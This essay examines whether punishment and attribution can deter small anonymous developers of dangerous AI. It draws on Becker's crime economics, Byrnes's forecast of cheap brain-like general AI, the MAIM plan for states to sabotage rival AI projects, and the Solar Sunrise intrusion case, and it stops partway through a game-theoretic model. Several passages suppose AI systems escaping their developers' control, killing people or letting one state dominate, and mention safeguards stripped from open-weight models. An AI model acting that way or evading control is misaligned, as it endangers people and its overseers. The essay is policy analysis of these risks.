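# Deterrence and attribution against anonymous small developers of dangerous AI

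## What a threat of punishment needs, and why cheap AI training would test it

Deterrence means preventing an act by giving people a reason not to commit it. Deterrence by punishment is the threat of a penalty for whoever commits the act, such as a prison sentence for burglary. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed and so hardly worth trying, as a good lock does. The lock works against any burglar, but a court can't impose the sentence without attribution, which means establishing, to a stated degree of confidence, who committed the burglary.

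Artificial intelligence may one day be an unusually hard case for threats of this kind. General AI is AI that can learn and carry out almost any intellectual task a person can, including long projects, without human help. If people could train it on cheap hardware, its builders would include small actors, meaning individuals or groups of at most a few dozen people, without a state's resources. Thousands might work in secret. Some would use their AI to attack, and others would lose control of it. Nobody knows of any such developer today, and researchers dispute whether training will ever become that cheap.

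### When a threat outweighs the gain

The usual test comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, set aside special theories of the criminal character. He assumed that a person offends when the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. The expected utility of an offence is

EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

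where p is the probability of conviction, f the punishment converted into money, Y the offender's income from the offence ("monetary plus psychic") and U the utility function. For someone indifferent to risk the expression shrinks to Y − p · f. Write b for the expected benefit over and above the best lawful alternative, and F for the loss that punishment brings. The threat then works when

p × F > b

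Suppose an attacker would gain 100 from an attack and lose 1,000 if punished. At a 5% chance of punishment, the expected loss is 50, which is less than the gain, so the threat fails. At 10% the expected loss equals the gain, and above 10% the threat succeeds. The break-even probability is the gain, b, divided by the loss from punishment, F.

For p to be high, someone must notice the attack, trace it to the right person, and then catch and punish that person. If investigators noticed nine attacks in ten, traced a third of those, and secured a penalty in half of the traced cases, p would be about 15%. Because these rates multiply, a low rate at any one step keeps p low, and with an anonymous attacker that step is likely to be attribution.

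Denial lowers the other side of the inequality, the attacker's expected benefit. If defences cut the attack's chance of success from certainty to one in five, that benefit drops from 100 to 20, and the 5% chance of punishment that was too low to deter the attacker before is now enough.

A risk-neutral offender responds only to the product p × F, so a state can in principle make up for poor detection with harsher penalties. Becker saw that a state could save money on police, judges and juries by convicting a smaller share of offenders and sentencing them proportionately more heavily, which would leave the expected punishment unchanged. He offered this as an explanation of why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts so severely while catching rather few offenders. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that a state should set an enormous penalty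 and do almost no policing.

Real offenders seem to respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, which already weakens that recommendation. A more basic problem is that F has a ceiling, because a court can take no more than an offender's property, liberty and, in some countries, life. The ceiling also varies from person to person. Becker measured the burden of prison as the earnings a convict forgoes plus the value he places on his lost freedom, and both may be small for someone with little to lose. If the ceiling is 1,000, deterring a crime with a benefit of 500 requires a chance of punishment above 50%. A benefit of 990 requires a chance above 99%, which no police force achieves, and if the benefit is above 1,000, even certain punishment does not deter the crime.

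### The forecast of training on a gaming card

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would resemble the human brain, has made the forecast under which this condition would be hardest to meet. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he argued that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will never become general AI, and that a different kind of learning algorithm will. He guesses that human-level AI of this kind will need roughly one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, both to train from scratch and to run. Training on a single GPU might take many months, so he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips instead, which he thinks would still be cheap and almost impossible to track.

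He also expects very little warning. He estimates that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. Once the method is known, tens of thousands of actors around the world would probably be able to train such a system. He usually says the new algorithm will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he holds that estimate loosely.

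The argument is that people founded sciences and built rockets with a brain that evolved for neither, so some learning algorithm capable of general intelligence exists. Byrnes thinks most of it sits in the cortex, a sheet of about 100 million similar repeating units that starts out close to random and then learns. The design must also be fairly compact, because it has to fit into a genome of some 25,000 genes that also specifies the rest of the body, and because evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees split. Nobody has yet worked out how the algorithm runs. Different algorithms can need very different amounts of computing for the same performance, so on this view we can infer little about what a brain-like system would need from what language models need.

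Byrnes has a separate reason for his low estimate of the remaining research. Language models gain their abilities quickly by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. He expects a system that can reach human-level understanding this way to surpass it with little extra effort. Most of the difficult work would then come early, while the method still looked like a curiosity. Because researchers publish their experiments with small models, the method would spread.

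Critics have attacked nearly every step of the argument. Some say a short genome does not prove that the brain is simple, because the brain is a messy organ and part of what makes it work may lie in chemistry and development outside the genes. Others point out that the brain has around 100 trillion synapses. If each corresponds to one stored number of a single byte, which is a crude assumption, a human-sized system needs about 100 terabytes of memory, thousands of times what a gaming card holds. Several rival designs for language models also perform only about as well as the standard one, which suggests that progress comes mostly from scale, though it may only show that related designs share a limit.

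Byrnes also has to explain why nobody has already found the better algorithm, given how much money is at stake. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but says that they do happen and that simple ideas can be hard to find. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, which had remained unproven despite a million-dollar prize. It was proved with the help of AI in November 2026, which fits poorly with his claim that language models run into a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. His critics had already suggested that training on problems with machine-checkable answers would take the models beyond that ceiling.

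If language models reach general AI first, large companies will get there before any hobbyist. Small developers might still need to be deterred, because the companies' systems might discover a cheaper training method, which could then leak. But defenders would already have powerful AI when those developers appeared.

This forecast is contested, and Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think along other lines. His figure of a single gaming card matters most here, but it is the one he supports least in the essay, where he presents it as a guess based on his reading of what the brain computes. The worry does not depend on that exact figure, though. He has in mind a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations if GPT-4 is the reference. A rough estimate of the computing a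 human brain does in a lifetime is about fifteen times higher, and that much computing cost around $200,000 in 2025. A small group could pay that, but not if the true requirement is ten thousand times higher.

A threat that restrains nearly every developer can be enough when there are only a handful of them but fail when there are thousands. The condition for deterring a single offender doesn't account for this. Suppose one developer in a thousand both wants to attack and would defy the threat. Among five developers, the chance that at least one attacks is about 0.5%. Among 10,000 who decide independently, it is above 99.99%, and the expected number of attacks is about ten.

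### What small actors can get in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest training run on record, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 25,000 times Byrnes's figure. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of the most expensive known run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023 and is now in the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

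Nobody could hide the buildings either, so a government that wanted to threaten an owner would know where the data centre was. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes a site in Memphis, Tennessee, with computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, a standard Nvidia data-centre chip, at a capital cost of $35.8 billion. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site at New Carlisle first. It can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego averages about 800. Epoch tracks such sites through satellite images and permits, and the database behind its *AI data centers* covers 86 of them, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing.

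Copying a finished model is far easier than training one. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 in July 2026, it planned to publish the full weights within days so that other organisations could host and alter the model (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Being able to modify a model also lets users remove its safeguards, a danger that Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) raised alongside the benefits.

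Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of the leading open models on 3 December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached those scores earlier with models they keep private, so the gap to the best existing systems could be larger.

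Other measures give different lags between open and closed models. Epoch AI found an average of four months between January and May 2026. For skill at computer intrusion, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the leading open model, GLM-5.3, with the closed frontier in October. A British government institute's analysis, which Semafor reported in August, put the lag in that skill at four to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, knowingly or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

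A model that is free to download can still be hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. Even at one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, so users need to buy or rent serious hardware. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer GPUs match frontier performance within a year or less. Private individuals can already afford some dangerous work. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users.

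Only a few companies train powerful models, and they are easy to find, but many people download and alter those models, often anonymously. None of these people has general AI, and the systems they do have are some months behind those of the leading laboratories. If Byrnes's forecast came true, neither limit would hold, because small actors could train the most capable systems themselves.

### Four kinds of small developer

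A threat's effect on such people would depend on what they want, because b and F vary so much from person to person.

The condition best fits a developer who wants financial gain, for instance through theft or extortion. Money is useful only to someone who is alive and free to spend it, so F is large compared with b, and a moderate p should be enough. Deterrence then depends on whether investigators can achieve that p.

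Someone who attacks to advance a cause, or to be noticed, draws what Becker would call psychic income from the act. Arrest may add to that income if a trial brings the publicity the attack was meant to win. Wanting credit therefore makes the punishment (F) less frightening, but it also gives the attacker a motive to reveal himself, which raises the probability of punishment (p).

A threat of punishment works poorly against a developer who wants destruction for its own sake. The benefit as he sees it may exceed any penalty, and if he expects to die in the attack, he has no later punishment to fear. Very large attacks add another problem, because someone must survive to impose the punishment. If success would leave nobody able to punish him, he faces punishment only if the attack fails, and his expected loss shrinks to (1 − s) × p × F, where s is the chance of success. The threat therefore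 weakens as his weapon improves. Denial can still deter him to some extent, because it lowers s.

The last kind of developer intends no harm, and is perhaps a researcher or hobbyist who wants to see whether the thing can be done. He may fear prison a great deal and still go ahead, because he does not believe anything will go wrong. If the law punishes only actual harm, he multiplies the penalty by his own estimate of the chance of an accident. If he puts that chance at one in a thousand and F is 1,000, the expected penalty is only 1, compared with his benefit of 100, even if punishment after an accident is certain. A penalty for the training itself would not depend on his estimate, but the authorities would have to find a training run that had not yet hurt anyone.

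## Deterrence between states: the proposal for mutual sabotage of AI projects

Most deterrence theory is about governments with nuclear weapons. American strategists developed it in the 1950s and 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were becoming able to destroy each other and neither could reliably stop the other's missiles. A 2025 plan to keep states from racing to build superintelligence is modeled on the same reasoning.

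### What the Cold War theory assumes

Around 1960, the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment, with Western Europe in mind. Enough allied troops could deny the Soviet army the territory it wanted. Long-range bombers could do little to hold that territory, but they could punish the Soviet Union for taking it. In Snyder's account, an attacker weighs the value of the objective against the losses it would suffer from each possible response, considering how likely each response is and whether the attack would still succeed. This attacker reasons much like Becker's offender, but courts routinely sentence convicted burglars, whereas a government has to decide whether to retaliate.

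The economist Thomas Schelling studied what makes that decision hard. If the Soviet army had overrun West Berlin, an American president who answered with nuclear weapons would have invited the destruction of American cities, so Soviet leaders had reason to doubt the threat. Schelling argued that a government can make such a threat more believable by deliberately making it hard for itself to back down. The small American garrison in Berlin could not have stopped an invasion, but its soldiers' deaths would have left the president little choice but to fight. Schelling also pointed out that a threat has to come with a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies, because someone who expects to suffer either way has no reason to comply.

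Robert Jervis, another political scientist, stressed in the 1970s that a threat's effect depends on what the opponent believes. Leaders miss signals that seem obvious to the sender. They also mistake a rival's defensive preparations for plans to attack, so a threat can cause the war it was meant to prevent.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, attribute the absence of total war between the superpowers in large part to second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate even after a nuclear attack. They add that such threats have limits. American nuclear weapons did not keep Russia out of Ukraine because the stakes were too low for Americans to risk a Russian counterstrike.

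The theory suits nuclear rivals because their situation has several features that other conflicts may lack:

- The opponents are few, and each knows who the others are.
- An attack reveals its origin, since satellites can see where a missile took off.
- Each side has cities and industries that it cannot hide or move and that the other could destroy.
- The leaders who would order an attack expect to live and govern afterwards, and so have something to lose. The victim's submarines would also survive to retaliate.
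- The two governments can tell each other what they will not tolerate, and can negotiate in a crisis.
- Retaliation is credible, at least when the victim's survival is at stake.

For deterrence to work, leaders need only be rational enough to weigh costs and benefits, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the AI safety institute MIRI that draws on the deterrence scholar Michael Mazarr.

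### How mutual sabotage would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

The proposal starts from the position of a state whose rival is about to build superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it might use it to design weapons that neutralise everyone else's nuclear forces, and could then dictate terms. If the rival loses control, the system might kill people everywhere. A government that believed in both dangers would rather sabotage the project than wait. Every government would then expect its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance before it succeeded, and would have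 little reason to make one.

The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation builds the next. In the interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks contrasted the roughly 200 researchers he thought OpenAI had with 100,000 AI copies working at a hundred times human speed. He suggested that such a process might produce superintelligence about a year later.

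Sabotage would begin quietly and become more severe if the rival continued its AI project. A state would first spy on the project and covertly degrade its training runs. It could then move to open cyberattacks, for instance on the power plant that supplies a data centre, and after that to missile strikes on the building. The most severe step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks thinks missiles would be unnecessary because cutting the power would be enough. He wants states to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would harm few people and be less likely to start a war.

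The plan depends on these projects being large and exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier development needs billions of dollars of hardware, in buildings so big and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. A site like New Carlisle is easy to find. The chips come through supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Security at most laboratories is lax enough for foreign intelligence services to follow the work, and Hendrycks added in the interview that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared.

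Despite its name, MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack (punishment). A state that practises MAIM disables a rival's project beforehand (denial). Only the hostilities at the top of the escalation ladder would punish the rival beyond the loss of its project. This matters for small developers because the best-known plan for deterring AI projects relies mainly on being able to find and disable them.

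### Unclear limits, hidden progress and the risk of war

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch. A country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of them big enough to justify an attack. MIRI adds that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a model's abilities can grow considerably after training. If the limit that triggers sabotage is fully automated research, a rival may notice the breach too late to respond. MIRI would therefore set the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

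Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that a threat doesn't need a precise limit. The United States has never specified exactly which attack would provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack. If verbal warnings fail, a state can use mild sabotage at first to show its rival that it has gone too far. This answer is reasonable for two governments that watch each other for years and can correct a misunderstanding.

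Hidden progress is harder to deal with. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats the difficulty of observing a rival's progress as one of the first limits of the nuclear analogy. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) applies the objection to MAIM, which depends on states seeing each other's progress. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

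Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They may be right, but this does not help a state decide whether to attack a project it cannot see clearly. They argue more persuasively that wary governments will accept verification only if someone can enforce it, and that mutual vulnerability provides the enforcement.

Sabotage might also fail to stop a determined rival. Developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from one saved before the damage. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI's essay describes, the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them.

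The prospect of delay may not deter a government when success is worth so much. Suppose a government values success at 1,000 and the project costs 100. It will go ahead unless its chance of success falls below 10%, so sabotage that cuts the chance from 60% to 30% would not stop it. If the government believes its survival is at stake and values success at 10,000, the chance has to fall below 1%. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argue that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so a state might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would still be useful, because a rival that had to protect its data centres would have less to spend on research and might choose less risky methods. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify.

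The remaining danger is that sabotage starts a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide that attacking American data centres was riskier than American superintelligence, which would mean the United States had deterred the sabotage. Rehman and colleagues also worry that bad intelligence could lead states to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for total power as the real aggression, and expect governments to accept sabotage as self-defence once they understand the stakes. They observe that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

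Delaney later reviewed the debate in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and estimated the odds for a case with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would sabotage American development severely enough to delay it by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. The figures are personal judgments, but they show that even someone who finds the logic strong doubts that it would hold between two states with every means of watching and threatening each other.

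Delaney also considers a sudden algorithmic breakthrough that would catch China unawares, but thinks this would be surprising given how steady progress has been. Byrnes forecasts such a breakthrough and expects it to spread to individuals.

### From a rival state to an unknown person

Imagine someone is training general AI at home on a few graphics cards. The government that wants to deter him does not know he exists.

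In the nuclear case there are few opponents, and analysts can spend whole careers on one of them. There might be thousands of small developers building dangerous AI, hidden among a far larger number of people with the same equipment. Suppose 100 million people own suitable graphics cards, 10,000 of them are secretly building general AI, and investigators have a test that is right 99% of the time. The test would flag 9,900 of the builders and about a million innocent owners, so only about one in a hundred of the people flagged would be a builder. If a state disabled every flagged machine, as MAIM would have it disable a rival's data centre, it would mostly be disabling computers used for gaming.

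An attack by such a person also might not reveal where it came from. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, warns that AI could help produce weapons that are very hard to trace, and could spread disinformation about who used them. A government that suspects the wrong person may do harm beyond leaving the attacker unpunished, because fear of wrongful blame also changes how innocent people behave.

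Hendrycks and Khoja insist that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the sabotage comes before any attack and works even if nobody knows who carried it out. This is true between states, since everyone knows who owns each data centre and where it is. But a state that wants to sabotage a hidden developer must first find out where the developer is working, which may be as hard as finding out who was behind an attack. A satellite could not tell the heat of a few graphics cards in a spare room from that of a neighbour's heating.

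A small developer also has much less that a government can threaten. The hardware at the Memphis site cost tens of billions of dollars and would take a long time to replace. His cards might cost a few thousand, and he can keep copies of his trained model elsewhere, so destroying his computer may not set him back. His liberty and his life matter far more to him, but a government cannot take them by remote sabotage and has to catch him first.

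States also last unusually long. A government that starts a war can expect its victim's allies and successors to hold it responsible for decades, and its leaders usually want to stay in power, whereas a lone attacker may have no plans beyond the attack. On the defending side, nuclear powers keep submarines at sea so that they can retaliate even after their cities are destroyed. Police forces and courts have no such reserve, and could track down and try a suspect only if much of ordinary society survived.

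A legislature can threaten an anonymous developer by publishing a criminal law, but the government cannot hear his reply. It cannot reassure him that he will go free if he stops, or find out whether he has misunderstood the law. The escalation ladder is useless as well, because the government would need his address to send a mild warning, and police who had the address could simply arrest him.

A state can threaten a small developer more credibly than it can threaten another state. An American president might hesitate to bomb a Chinese data centre for fear of retaliation, but prosecutors send dangerous people to prison every day at almost no risk to the country. The exceptions would be developers who are protected by a hostile government or whose AI is powerful enough to retaliate with. Other developers can be fairly sure that the state would punish them if it found them, so their doubts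 will be about whether it can find them.

### Denying small actors the means

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence only for states, as a way to influence what those states intend. For rogue actors they propose limiting capabilities instead, and they place terrorism under nonproliferation. Hendrycks himself holds that powerful nations can deter each other in various ways but that non-state actors cannot be robustly deterred.

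For small actors, the paper that proposes mutual sabotage instead recommends denying them advanced chips, model weights and help with dangerous tasks. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, much as they do with the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons. Laboratories would protect the weights of their strongest models from theft. AI companies would build in safeguards that detect and refuse dangerous requests, as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

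Rival powers have a reason to cooperate on this, because a terrorist with a biological weapon threatens all of them. Hendrycks said in the interview that an AI with expert knowledge of viruses would therefore warrant joint controls and would probably not provoke sabotage between superpowers. The two parts of the strategy are in tension, though, because laboratories would have to be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but open enough for foreign governments to monitor and disrupt.

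Generous and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep such knowledge from spreading, because safeguards on models break easily and no country controls what others release. In November 2025 they saw no sign that AI let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of a society, but they warned that this might reflect only the current state of the technology. They had found no satisfactory response to the possibility that it would change.

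If Byrnes's forecast is correct, a small developer could get around all three forms of denial. Tracking advanced chips would not catch someone who needed only a gaming card. A developer who trained his own model would not need to steal weights, and he could use the model without going through a company that might refuse his requests.

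## Teenagers mistaken for Iraq: who gets blamed when attribution is uncertain

Unlike a missile launch, a computer intrusion does not reveal its origin. It can pass through machines in several countries, so the address the victim sees may belong to someone uninvolved. When the US Defense Department faced such intrusions in February 1998, during a crisis with Iraq, senior officials feared that Iraq was responsible, but the intruders turned out to be teenagers.

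### The Solar Sunrise intrusions

Iraq had declared three sites off-limits to United Nations weapons inspectors in January, and by 6 February the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf. The intrusions ran from 1 to 26 February, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. By the 25th the FBI knew of at least 11 compromised military systems. None was classified, but the armed forces used such systems for the logistics and administration behind any deployment. The intruders had reached them through other people's computers, including one belonging to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq.

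Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise. The FBI's *SOLAR SUNRISE COMPUTER INTRUSION*, a memo sent to its field offices on 18 February 1998, reported that the scale and timing of the intrusions had raised major concerns at the Defense Department. According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre warned Clinton, while investigators were still looking for the culprits, that a real cyber war might be starting and that Iraq might be behind it.

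It is less clear how firmly officials believed Iraq was responsible. Later accounts often say that they blamed Iraq outright. But *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998), a Defense Department news report from that March, quotes Hamre as saying that after about a week officials thought the intruders were probably hackers, but could not be sure because part of the trail ran overseas. Hamre was speaking after the FBI had found the culprits, so hindsight may have coloured his memory.

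The best-known and least certain detail of the case comes from James Adams, who ran a company concerned with protecting infrastructure. He said in August 1998 that investigators had tracked the source to a building in Abu Dhabi, and that Americans who went there to deal with the threat found only a router, a device that passes internet traffic along. Later accounts call these Americans a strike team. The National Security Archive's history, which draws on declassified files, covers the Emirnet connection but does not mention any such mission. A brief item from OODA Loop, a security news service, says the FBI followed a trail to the Emirates "to no avail". Someone probably did follow the trail there, but the evidence for an armed team is thin.

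Ordinary detective work solved the case. According to an agent's statement from March 1998, later released by the Air Force Office of Special Investigations (2015), investigators linked one file transfer to an internet provider in California, whose records pointed to two customers. Agents searched the boys' homes on 25 February, and one boy described an Israeli who had been teaching him to break into computers. The Israeli suspect then confessed to a reporter. He supplied account names and passwords as proof, and the Air Force found that they were genuine.

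The two Californians pleaded guilty to juvenile delinquency. In November 1998, when they were 16 and 17, a federal judge gave them three years' probation and barred them from using computers without supervision, according to *Pentagon Kids Kicked Off Grid* (1998). Government Executive's *Pentagon hackers sentenced to life in real world* (1998) quoted a lawyer for one of them as saying the boys had only wanted to see whether they could get in.

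The Israeli, Ehud Tenenbaum, first received six months of community service and a fine of about $18,000. The Register's *Solar Sunrise hacker ‘Analyzer’ escapes jail* also reports a year's probation and a suspended two-year prison sentence. Prosecutors appealed, and a Tel Aviv court raised the punishment to 18 months in prison, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported. According to Haaretz's *Pentagon hacker 'The Analyzer' to start jail term Tuesday* (2002), Israel's High Court rejected his appeal and he was due to start the term in June 2002, more than four years after the intrusions.

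Investigators found the right people within about three weeks, but a government that had decided to retaliate in the first week might have attacked the wrong country.

### Three errors and a model

Economists and political scientists have studied what this kind of uncertainty does to threats. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. They distinguish three errors:

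- **Misidentification** means blaming an attack on someone who did not commit it. Besides Solar Sunrise, their examples include the 2016 theft of files from the Democratic National Committee. Suspicion fell at first on a lone Romanian hacker, and American authorities later concluded that Russian agencies had invented him.
- **Detection failure** means not noticing that an attack has taken place. For more than a year, Iranian officials put the damage from the Stuxnet worm down to faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage.
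- **A false alarm** means perceiving an attack when there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database. Hackers working for the party's own Michigan branch had staged it as a test.

The Register called Solar Sunrise America's first full-blown "infowar false alarm", but by these definitions it was a misidentification, since the intrusions were real.

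The model has one defender and n possible attackers. With probability γ, one of them gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender does not see this decision, only a signal, s, which stands for all its evidence, such as the location of a server or the style of the code. The defender never retaliates after the signal "business as usual". After any other signal, it may retaliate against one suspect, several or none.

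Attacker i gains xᵢ from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against him. In Becker's terms, xᵢ is the benefit of the crime divided by the loss from punishment. The defender gains yᵢ by retaliating against a guilty attacker. If the target is innocent, the defender still gains yᵢ but also loses 1, which leaves the defender worse off because yᵢ is always below 1.

Each attacker compares his chance of retaliation if he attacks with his chance if he does not. Let πᵢ(s) be the probability of signal s when i has attacked, π₀(s) its probability when nobody has, and rᵢ(s) the probability that the defender retaliates against i after seeing it. Attacker i attacks when xᵢ is above the cutoff

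xᵢ* = Σₛ [πᵢ(s) − π₀(s)] × rᵢ(s)

The sum over all the signals is how much attacking raises his chance of facing retaliation. Suppose he would face retaliation 40% of the time after attacking and, because of false alarms, 10% of the time after doing nothing. The cutoff is then 0.3, so he attacks if he would gain more than 30% of what he would lose from retaliation. Under Becker's simple rule, the cutoff would be 0.4. False alarms weaken the threat because, as Schelling saw, people who may suffer anyway have less reason to comply.

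The defender starts from what it knows about each suspect and updates on the evidence. Write aᵢ for the probability that i attacks when he gets the chance. After signal s, the probability that i is guilty is

βᵢ(s) = γ aᵢ πᵢ(s) / { n π₀(s) + γ Σⱼ aⱼ [πⱼ(s) − π₀(s)] }

The numerator is how often i attacks and produces this signal, and the denominator is how often the signal appears for any reason, including attacks by others and false alarms. The defender retaliates when yᵢ exceeds 1 − βᵢ(s), the probability that i is innocent. A defender with a yᵢ of 0.25 must be more than 75% sure that i attacked. A court that convicts only above 95% certainty behaves as if yᵢ were 0.05.

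### How one attacker gives cover to the rest

Each attacker's risk of retaliation depends on how active the other suspects are, because the defender considers this when judging who is guilty. Suppose there are two suspects, A and B, who attack equally often, and the evidence from an attack is twice as likely if B is guilty as if A is. The defender is then 67% sure that it was B. If A becomes three times as active, the same evidence makes B only 40% likely to be guilty. A defender that needs 60% certainty would have retaliated against B before but now will not, so B has less to fear and attacks more often.

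The model's main result is that if any attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them attack at least as often as before, and usually more often. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Wolitzky warned that if the United States always retaliated first against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

The effect stays limited because suspicion is relative. If every attacker doubled his attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before and would face at least as much retaliation. Baliga and colleagues prove that their model has only one equilibrium, meaning one set of strategies that nobody would want to change given what the others are doing. In some economic models of crime waves, by contrast, offenders overwhelm the police, so the same town could settle at either a low or a high crime rate.

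Attackers may also pass themselves off as someone else, which is called a false flag. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to disrupt the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. North Korea was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. In an extension of the model, one attacker can imitate any of the others. Other things being equal, he more often imitates those who are more aggressive, who are easier to imitate, or whose attacks are easier to detect and identify. When a suspect of this last kind really attacks, the evidence usually points to him, so the defender has good reason to trust evidence against him, and this makes him useful to frame.

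A reputation for aggression can also protect the aggressor. In 2009, the Information Warfare Monitor research group uncovered the GhostNet intrusions. Investigators traced them to China but could not rule out another state working through Chinese computers. Baliga and colleagues think this kind of doubt helps explain why the United States seemed so reluctant to retaliate. The teenagers' route through the Emirates had a similar effect to a false flag, whether or not they meant to incriminate Iraq.

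### When better attribution makes deterrence worse

One might expect any improvement in attribution to strengthen deterrence. In the model, four kinds always do, or at least never weaken it:

- detecting more attacks, if the defender always identifies the newly detected attackers correctly
- detecting more attacks without changing how well the defender can identify those behind them
- reducing false alarms
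- missing an attack altogether where the defender would otherwise have noticed it but not blamed the attacker with enough confidence to retaliate

The last of these is odd because it means knowing less. Knowing less can help because an attack that is detected but not traced to its source makes the evidence about other suspects less clear. Baliga and colleagues apply this to Solar Sunrise. They argue that if the mistake made American officials afraid to respond to real Iraqi attacks, the United States would have been better off unable to detect independent hackers at all.

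This argument does not fit the case very well. It assumes that the hackers faced no retaliation anyway, so missing their attack would not embolden them. But police caught all three and courts punished them, which was possible only because the Air Force had noticed the intrusions and begun collecting evidence. The model also gives the defender only one signal and one decision, whereas real investigators can wait and learn more. Ignoring unsolved attacks might make sense when choosing targets for military retaliation, but it would be a poor rule for criminal investigations.

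Two other changes can backfire. The first is better detection of attacks that are hard to attribute. In the paper's example, Israel and Saudi Arabia may attack Iran, which retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who did it. At first, Iran misses a third of each country's attacks and mistakes another third of the Saudi attacks for Israeli ones. Evidence that points to Israel is right 76% of the time, and evidence that points to Saudi Arabia is always right, so Iran retaliates in both cases. This deters some attacks, with Israel using 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia 50%.

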